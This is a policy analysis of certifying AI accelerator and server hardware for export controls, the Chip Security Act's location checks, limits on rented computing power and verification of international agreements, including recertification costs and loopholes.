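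### Example: a four-week hold

Delay costs money even if the certificate itself is free. Suppose a maker has finished $300 million of servers and cannot ship them until an agency approves a change, and that its capital costs 8 percent a year. (These figures are assumed too.) The cost of holding the servers for four weeks is

**$300 million × 0.08 × 4 ÷ 52 ≈ $1.8 million**

At roughly $300,000 per server, the cost spread over 1,000 machines is about $1,800 each, or 0.6 percent of the price. The total, about $1.8 million, is more than 700 times what NIST charges to review a vulnerability fix.

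Losing the use of the servers can cost far more. The 1,000 servers contain 8,000 accelerators, and if each could be rented for $2 an hour, the owner would lose about $10.8 million in revenue over four idle weeks. The owner would save on electricity during the hold, and a customer whose building isn't ready would lose nothing. But if the data centre is finished and customers are waiting, the loss would be several times the capital cost.

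A maker that expects a four-week wait can submit the change before production starts and avoid most of the cost. If the wait might last a year, the maker is more likely to keep selling the old version. Customers then receive improvements late or never, and no estimate of compliance costs includes that loss.

### Reducing the number of reviews

Approving a whole family of products together is the simplest way to cut the number of reviews. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Resources* describes categories under which several hardware models can share a certificate if they differ only in certain ways, such as their storage devices or ports. A certificate for a server family could likewise cover different numbers of memory modules. However, a maker could add a substantially different product to the family. Huawei has already used the Ascend 910 name for chips from two foundries. A family certificate should therefore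 list what may vary and treat everything else as fixed.

Under the NIST scheme, a maker can also move an approved security block from one chip to another for $2,500, provided the laboratory confirms that nothing relevant to security has changed and repeats the tests on the manufactured chip. This would suit accelerators, because Nvidia could keep the same attestation hardware through several generations while changing the calculating units around it. But any flaw in that hardware would carry over to every generation that used it, and a certifier that had already approved the block would have less reason to look for one.

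Some schemes review only the change, as the FCC does with Class II and NIST does with vulnerability fixes. The obvious loophole is a series of small changes. Suppose an export rule ignored any rise in TPP of less than 10 percent since the last approved version. A maker could raise the H200's TPP by 9 percent at a time:

15,832 → 17,257 → 18,810 → 20,503 → 22,348

After four updates, none of them reportable, the chip would exceed the ceiling of 21,000. Measuring each change against the original certified figure instead of the latest one closes this loophole. The existing H200 rule comes close to this, because the exporter must explain any change in the figures since the model's launch.

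NIST measures changes against the previously validated version, so in principle a maker could replace all ten of a module's security services in five updates of two each. It would gain little, because the five updates would cost $27,500 in fees, more than any full submission, and the laboratory would have to run the full set of repeat tests each time. Splitting changes this way is a serious loophole only where a small change gets a much lighter check.

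A maker can also misdescribe a change to get a quicker review, for instance by including new features in an urgent security fix. NIST therefore requires the laboratory to confirm that the fix contains no other changes. The laboratory can do this only if the maker hands over the source code of both versions, which Nvidia might be reluctant to do for accelerator firmware.

Requiring makers to give notice of a change, rather than get approval for it, saves the most time. The maker reports the change and ships immediately, as carmakers can when they correct a connected-vehicle declaration, and officials can check a sample of the notices later. This is good enough if mistakes can be undone. If a federal agency discovers that a server's new power board contains a chip from SMIC, the contractor can replace the board. If BIS discovers, after a batch of accelerators has reached Shenzhen, that they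 were faster than the licence allowed, it can punish the exporter but is unlikely to get the chips back. Notice therefore suits purchasing rules better than export licences, though it could still work for exports when the change doesn't affect performance, such as a different fan.

Faster review would reduce the need for all these shortcuts. Celi and colleagues describe software that lists the evidence a laboratory must submit for its type of module and immediately rejects incomplete submissions, before they reach a reviewer. NIST is adding the system to its working programme in 2026. So far it handles only first submissions, but Celi and colleagues expect to extend it to vulnerability fixes and other changes. It checks that the evidence is complete and consistent, but they still want a human reviewer to judge whether a submission makes sense.

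### Who bears the cost

The maker initially pays for recertification, and the cost per unit depends on how many units it sells. Nvidia could spread a $200,000 certification over a million accelerators at 20 cents each. A small company that sells 500 servers a year would pay $400 per server if it had to recertify annually. That is a minor expense on a $300,000 AI server. Delay is a bigger problem for small server makers, because it ties up a larger share of their money than of a large maker's. A small maker of power boards that sell for a few hundred dollars could not absorb a similar cost per unit. Its customers might switch to a larger, certified supplier, leaving fewer suppliers in a shortage.

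Small firms also find it harder to change laboratories. Under NIST's rules, a maker that takes a revalidation to a new laboratory must supply the old version's design files and source code and, for most changes, the earlier test report. A company that has kept poor records may have to stay with its first laboratory, whatever the laboratory charges. Firms that sell another company's module under their own name have an easier route, which requires the original maker's written permission and a $2,500 fee to NIST.

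Buyers face higher prices and have fewer products to choose from, because some makers won't bother to certify. Celi and colleagues acknowledge that delays limit the products available to organizations that must use validated cryptography. Federal agencies are the main such buyers, so taxpayers bear part of the cost.

Independent repairers face the most difficulty. The FCC generally lets only the holder of a certification make Class I and Class II changes, though for some kinds of radio equipment another company can make a Class II change if it supplies the test results. Under a similar rule for servers, a technician could replace a failed power board with an identical one, since the hardware would stay the same. But five years after the sale, the original board may be out of production, and the technician would have to fit a substitute without knowing which foundry made its chips.

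If every such repair needed approval, owners would have to go back to the maker or scrap machines that a $500 part could have fixed. A scheme could avoid this by requiring makers to publish the substitutes they have approved and letting repairers record which one they fitted. The workshop that doubles the memory of graphics cards would still need a new certificate for the modified cards, because its customers are buying a product that Nvidia did not make.

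## Which controls certified content can support

Certifying hardware content helps to enforce a control if five premises hold:

1. Compliance depends on what the hardware contains.
2. The company or government that signs the declaration knows what the hardware contains.
3. Somebody can catch a false statement.
4. Somebody can find hardware that nobody declared.
5. Records keep pace when hardware changes, moves or gets a new owner.

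Even a perfect content certificate can't show compliance with a control that doesn't depend on content. More testing or better records can often fix weaknesses in the other premises. For example, the proposed ban on federal purchases of certain Chinese chips depends entirely on content, but the company that signs the certificate seldom knows which foundry made each small part.

The premises hold to very different degrees for four kinds of control:

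| | Export limits by performance | Required security functions | Limits on rented computing power | International agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance depends on content | Yes for classifying a chip, only partly for a licence | Yes, if the function is on the chip | Content supplies one number | Partly, but also on quantity, place and use |
| The signer knows the facts | Yes | Knows that the function exists, not how well it resists attack | Knows its machines, but not always who owns its customers | May not know of every private or smuggled chip |
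| Somebody can catch a false statement | Yes | Partly, by trying to break the function | Yes about chips, with difficulty about customers | Yes at declared sites |
| Somebody can find undeclared hardware | Rarely | Sometimes, when a chip stops answering | Rarely | Only large sites, with any confidence |
| Records keep pace | Yes, because performance follows from the design | Only if somebody retests after firmware updates | Customers can change daily | Only if states report every move |
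| Certification is | Sufficient for classifying, useful for licences | Useful | Mostly beside the point | Useful for declared hardware |

### Export limits by performance

Every export decision starts with classifying the chip, and certification works well for this. A chip's design determines its total processing performance (TPP), so one good certificate can settle the classification of every H200 that Nvidia makes.

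A licence also depends on the buyer. Under the January 2026 rule on H200-class exports to China, exporters must confirm that no banned user will get access to the chips, even remotely or after the sale, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Testing every chip in a shipment would not show whether a cloud company in Shanghai will rent them to a military institute next year.

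Smugglers often do not need to misstate a chip's performance. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* summarizes several routes into China traced by C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade. Chinese universities and research institutes bought accelerators as one item in large contracts with small regional suppliers. C4ADS found 56 chips worth $1.7 million sold this way between July 2025 and January 2026. A Hong Kong company traded $8.7 million of chips on one day in March 2025. Some of the expensive shipments in the data had no recorded weight, insurance or freight cost, and their declared values were suspiciously round. The clues in those cases were in customs records, and a certificate of the chips' performance would have added nothing.

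The licensed route is also small compared with smuggling. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Nvidia said in November 2026 that it had stopped selling licensed H200s, according to the reporter Maggie Eastland. BIS requires laboratory tests only from exporters who apply for a licence.

Certification is enough to decide which rules apply to a chip, and it is useful as one part of a licence application. It cannot show who uses the chip afterwards.

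### The Chip Security Act

Some controls would require chips to have a security function. Because a chip either has the function or lacks it, compliance can depend directly on the chip's content. The main American example is the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI accelerators to have a way to verify their location.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in 2026 with overwhelming support, and the Senate added a companion version to its annual defence authorization bill, according to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations*. The AI Overwatch Act, on chip sales to China, and the Match Act, on chipmaking equipment, went in with it. On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the three measures needed to be included in the final defence bill. Both chambers still have to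 pass that bill, but Eastland notes that Congress has passed one every year for half a century.

*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (Huizenga, 2025), a discussion draft from August 2025, shows how the scheme might work, though the final text may differ. The Commerce Department would have a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered accelerators before they are exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism could be a programme of on-site audits, or periodic certifications by an American company that it has accounted for all its chips and keeps them under secure control, so it need not be on the chip. It could also be a ping check, which verifies location using timed signals.

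The draft would not require Commerce to mandate location hardware or a "kill switch" that disables chips remotely. It exempts foundries that don't design the chips they make, as well as products not marketed for AI data centres. Licence holders would have to report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with. Commerce could keep a record of each chip's location and user, but the drafters had not decided what it would contain and left a question in the text: "What is the record that is required to be maintained?"

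The value of certification depends on which mechanism Commerce chooses. An auditor who visits a data centre needs a list of serial numbers and perhaps an attestation from each chip. A ping check needs a function that testers have tried to break, because Nvidia can vouch that its firmware answers pings but not that the firmware would withstand a skilled attacker.

*Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, compared methods on whether they were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Jacob Feldgoise, who worked on the study, told Tavenner that only ping checks and physical inspections met all four criteria. Video inspections, posting chips back for examination and inventory software fell short on security. The team also simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections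 never found more diverted chips per dollar than ping checks.

CSET warned that location checks have "significant shortcomings". One is that a ping shows only where a chip is. Recognizing a diverted chip also requires knowing where it should be, which may change with every resale. CSET recommends making one body, either BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party, responsible for knowing each chip's intended location. Without such a record, a certified location function would show that a chip was in Thailand, but not whether its owner had permission to send it there.

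BIS would also have to find out why chips stop responding. Suppose a million accelerators abroad have a working ping function, and each month 1 percent go silent for innocent reasons such as repairs, while smugglers take 2,000 offline. BIS would get 12,000 alerts a month, of which one in six would involve smuggling. It could group alerts by owner, since 500 chips going silent together in one warehouse are more suspicious than one failed server. But an owner who says that a whole building has lost its connection may be telling the truth, and an inspector would have to visit to check.

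### Objections from Nvidia and other critics

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says that Nvidia's representatives reacted in private technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an interview in *MIT Technology Review*. Foster said they never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account.

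Nvidia's own product has since weakened the claim of infeasibility. On 30 November 2026 the company said it would require some overseas cloud providers that specialize in AI to use Fleet Intelligence, software that checks which chips they have and where. The software already covers more than 100,000 accelerators, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. This is good evidence that tracking works for customers who cooperate, but much weaker evidence that it would work against shell companies, which are unlikely to install the software, or owners who tamper with it. Nvidia would also have a conflict of interest in tracking its own customers. CSET's proposal would avoid this by having a third party certified by BIS run the system.

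When *MIT Technology Review* asked about tracking in October, Nvidia replied that the diversion found so far was insignificant beside the computing capacity China already has, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). The estimate of 450,000 smuggled chips is uncertain, but if it is roughly right, the diversion was large. Feldgoise told Tavenner that detected cases give only a minimum, since nobody knows what share of smuggling investigators find.

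Nvidia's strongest argument concerns security. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that kill switches and backdoors built into chips would be a gift to hackers. A hostile government that learned how to trigger a kill switch could shut down hospitals' computers as well as smugglers'. The 2025 draft requires no such switch, so the argument applies with more force to a stricter bill that Foster plans to introduce next year. According to Infobae, that bill would require a licence to operate advanced processors, and each processor would have to verify its licence before connecting. Certification would matter much more under that bill, because a flaw in the licensing function could disable honest customers' machines.

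Other critics doubt the value of knowing a chip's location. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of an accelerator in Singapore, which would give the same ping whether it was running cloud services for an American company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China. The objection is correct about remote use but doesn't apply to smuggling, since a chip whose ping places it in Shenzhen when its licence is for Singapore has plainly been diverted.

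Certification is useful for this control because a required function that nobody has tested offers little protection. But certification shows only that chips leave the factory with a function that passed its tests. Finding diverted chips also requires a record of where they belong and people to follow up on alerts.

### A "High Security" certificate

The Chip Security Act would require makers to secure their chips. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, a 2025 paper by Burga for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposed rewarding makers that did so. It built on an exception in the AI Diffusion Rule that let a company in most countries receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. Burga proposed cutting this limit to 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s, for companies in places with a high risk of smuggling, but keeping the old limit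 for chips with a "High Security" certificate from BIS.

BIS would have certified each chip model once, covering all identical units. To qualify, a model would need features that let BIS regularly check that chips had not moved to a forbidden country, or features that made the chips much less useful for forbidden purposes, such as slower links to other chips. Both kinds of feature would have to resist tampering or make it costly. The maker would have to prove that the model qualified, because BIS lacked the staff and expertise to do all the testing. BIS could revoke the certificate if somebody found a way around the protection.

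Burga pointed to a precedent from 2016, when BIS exempted data from normal export restrictions if companies encrypted it to a high standard. Large cloud providers adopted the standard and now advertise it. This suggests that an exemption can motivate companies to adopt a standard, but it is less encouraging about security, because a smuggler who owns a certified chip, unlike an encryption user, wants the protection to fail.

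Under the proposal, smugglers who defeated a certified feature could have bought no more chips than the existing exception already allowed, so the controls would have been no weaker than before. The November 2026 rule removed that protection by abolishing the exception. BIS now requires licences for Brazil and for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, which were all on Burga's list of risky places. A "High Security" certificate could still earn an exporter a faster or more favourable review, but that would loosen the current rules, and a defective certificate would let more chips through.

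The 2025 draft of the Chip Security Act contains a similar incentive. If Commerce identified worthwhile improvements to the first mechanisms, it would have to develop rewards for adopting them, including faster licensing. Commerce would also report to Congress on whether better-protected chips should be allowed into more countries.

This kind of reward relies more on the certificate than a simple requirement does. If BIS rejects chips that lack the function, the rest of the licence review still protects against a bad buyer, but if the certificate replaces part of that review, the protection depends on the function working. A cautious scheme would start with small allowances and raise them as evidence accumulated that the functions keep working in the field.

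### Computing power rented from data centres

A Chinese company can rent time on American accelerators in other countries instead of importing them. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that rented machines supply two-fifths of China's AI computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule requires a licence once a foreign data centre gives companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than 12 million TPP.

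For a single type of chip, the sum is

**Aggregate TPP = TPP per chip × number of chips those companies can use**

An H100 has the same TPP as an H200, so the limit in H100s is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

The limit allows access to at most 757 H100s, or about 333 B200s at a TPP of roughly 36,000 each.

Hardware content supplies only the TPP per chip. That figure is public, so operators hardly need a certificate to find it.

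The number of chips and the identity of the customers have to come from the data centre. Suppose an operator in Norway has 10,000 H200s and rents 700 of them, with a combined 11.1 million TPP, to a Chinese company. If the customer then rents another 100, the total rises to 12.7 million and the operator needs a licence, even though it has not bought or moved any chips or updated their firmware. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS treats such a change of use as a transfer within the country, and the operator is responsible even if somebody else imported the chips.

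The rule also counts access across "linked" data centres, which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Two sites with 400 chips each for Chinese customers could together exceed the limit, depending on how the operator has connected them. Law firms' summaries leave it unclear whether the operator must add up the shares of separate Chinese customers, because the National Law Review describes access for "a company" and Morrison Foerster writes of "companies".

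Identifying a data centre's customers is harder than counting its chips. BIS expects exporters to get records of the data centre's checks on its customers, including indirect owners. If the data centre will not provide enough information, the National Law Review says the exporter has a warning sign it must resolve, while WilmerHale says the exporter is presumed to know of a violation. A customer from a permitted country could also rent the machines and train a model for a Chinese company. The data centre would then depend on that customer to disclose its own customers, much as a server maker depends on its suppliers to disclose their foundries.

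One exemption depends on what the software does. Operators may supply unlimited computing power for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content, if the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. The same accelerator could run a recommender system or train a language model, and its certified content would not show which. A certified metering function that recorded workloads might eventually help. Burga mentions metering as a way to detect violations without revealing sensitive data, but the operator would still have to identify the customer.

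The control also has legal and geographic limits unrelated to evidence. BIS had previously advised that export rules didn't cover the service of supplying computing power, and had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give it authority over that service. Congress has not passed the bill, so WilmerHale questions whether BIS has the legal power to impose every part of the rule. Nvidia says it supports legislation to settle the matter, and Eastland reports that the AI Overwatch Act contains provisions on remote access. The rule also covers only data centres abroad, and ChinaTalk's discussion raised the possibility that Chinese companies would rent machines in northern Virginia instead.

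For this control, certifying hardware is mostly beside the point. Billing records, network diagrams and documents about ownership would tell an investigator far more.

### Declarations between states

No international agreement limits AI accelerators, but researchers have studied how states might verify compliance with one. Suppose two governments agreed to declare all their large clusters, listing the number and type of chips at each site, and to let inspectors visit. Inspectors would pick chips at random, read their serial numbers, request cryptographic attestations and compare the results with the list. This could work well at declared sites, because even a modest random sample would probably expose a list with many false entries.

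Certification would work differently between governments than under national rules. A person can go to prison for making a false declaration to BIS, but no court can impose that penalty on a government. Each side might also distrust certificates that depend on the other's companies. Nvidia holds the keys behind its chips' attestations, so Chinese officials might suspect that an American agency could forge the attestations, and American officials would have similar doubts about Huawei's chips.

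Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, recommend using several overlapping methods so that defeating one would not defeat the whole system. They describe six largely independent approaches: one uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three depend on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. They caution that many of the key technologies do not exist yet or have not faced serious attempts to defeat them. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, worked from deliberately pessimistic assumptions and likewise concluded that checks on computing hardware may be feasible but face large unsolved problems.

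A declaration can be accurate in every entry and still omit a facility, so nuclear inspectors distinguish between its correctness and its completeness. Before 1991 the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly inspected the sites that Iraq had declared, while Iraq ran a secret uranium enrichment programme elsewhere. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on one occasion, but the agency's analysis of samples indicated several occasions. The agency could detect this because the declared material carried physical traces of the undeclared work.

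Accelerators carry few such traces. A declared H200 shows nothing about whether its owner has another thousand in a different province, and no amount of sampling from the list can select a chip that isn't on it. Inspectors would have to approach completeness from the other side, by estimating how many chips a country should have:

**Unaccounted chips = made + imported − exported − scrapped − declared**

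Suppose production and trade records suggest that a country has 5 million accelerators, with a margin of error of 3 percent, and its government declares 4.9 million. The gap of 100,000 chips is within the 150,000-chip margin, so it could be a bookkeeping error or undeclared chips. If they were H200s, 100,000 undeclared chips would be about 132 times the November rule's limit for Chinese customers of a data centre.

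A few foundries make nearly all advanced logic dies, and three companies make most high-bandwidth memory, so their records would give two separate estimates of how many accelerators exist. However, the records would have to cover years before the agreement, and they can be badly wrong about who received the chips, as they were for the dies TSMC made for Sophgo. A government might also honestly not know about smuggled chips, and officials in Beijing would face an awkward choice about whether to declare chips that reached China in violation of American law.

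Power use offers another check on large hidden sites. At 700 watts each, 100,000 H200s would draw 70 megawatts before cooling, enough to need a large grid connection and a building that satellites could see. A government that spread the chips over 100 ordinary buildings, at 0.7 megawatts each, would be much harder to catch. But the chips would be less useful for training one large model, because they would have to exchange results over long distances. The sites that matter most for such training are therefore the easiest to find, though scattered chips could still serve users or run many smaller jobs.

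Certified content lets inspectors identify the chips they are shown and add up their computing power in a common unit, but it cannot establish that they have been shown every chip. If an agreement limited how states used their chips, for example by restricting large training runs, inspectors would also need evidence of what the chips were doing.

### The agencies' capacity to enforce

Certification reduces an agency's workload most when one fact covers many chips, such as a performance figure that applies to every H200. A review of a customer covers only that customer and can become outdated if the company is sold. Controls that depend most on facts about buyers therefore need the most officials.

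BIS already relies on trade data, intelligence, tips from industry, companies' own disclosures and overseas visits to find diversion. Feldgoise told Tavenner that nobody should expect these methods to prevent all smuggling, and that the goal is to detect and disrupt large rings.

BIS was already short of staff, and the new rules give it much more work. It has to review chip designers' applications for approval and case-by-case licences for five more countries. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit must get licences by 17 February 2027 to continue. If the defence bill becomes law this winter with the 2025 draft's timetable intact, BIS will also need a location rule in force by about the end of 2027. The November rule reduced one burden by abolishing the special authorization for data centres, but that programme had required its members to keep inventory logs.

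The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) unusually credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the November rule. WilmerHale reads this as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule. BIS must now answer companies' questions about a rule that other officials wrote.

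Other bodies could do some of the work. Burga suggests that the Defense Department and the National Institute of Standards and Technology help evaluate security functions, while chipmakers pay for the tests. CSET would have a third party run the ping servers. The November rule also puts pressure on foreign governments, since the Commerce Department says it may respond to countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or new licence requirements. None of these bodies could take over criminal investigations, though, and more pings and reports would produce more cases to investigate.

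Heavier penalties could partly make up for the shortage of inspectors. ChinaTalk's discussion argued that export controls need an equivalent of the BNP Paribas case, in which the French bank agreed in 2014 to pay nearly $9 billion for violating American sanctions. Banks have since had strong reasons to check their customers. A chipmaker or reseller that feared a penalty on that scale would probably check a new buyer in Malaysia more carefully than if it only had to keep a signed form on file.
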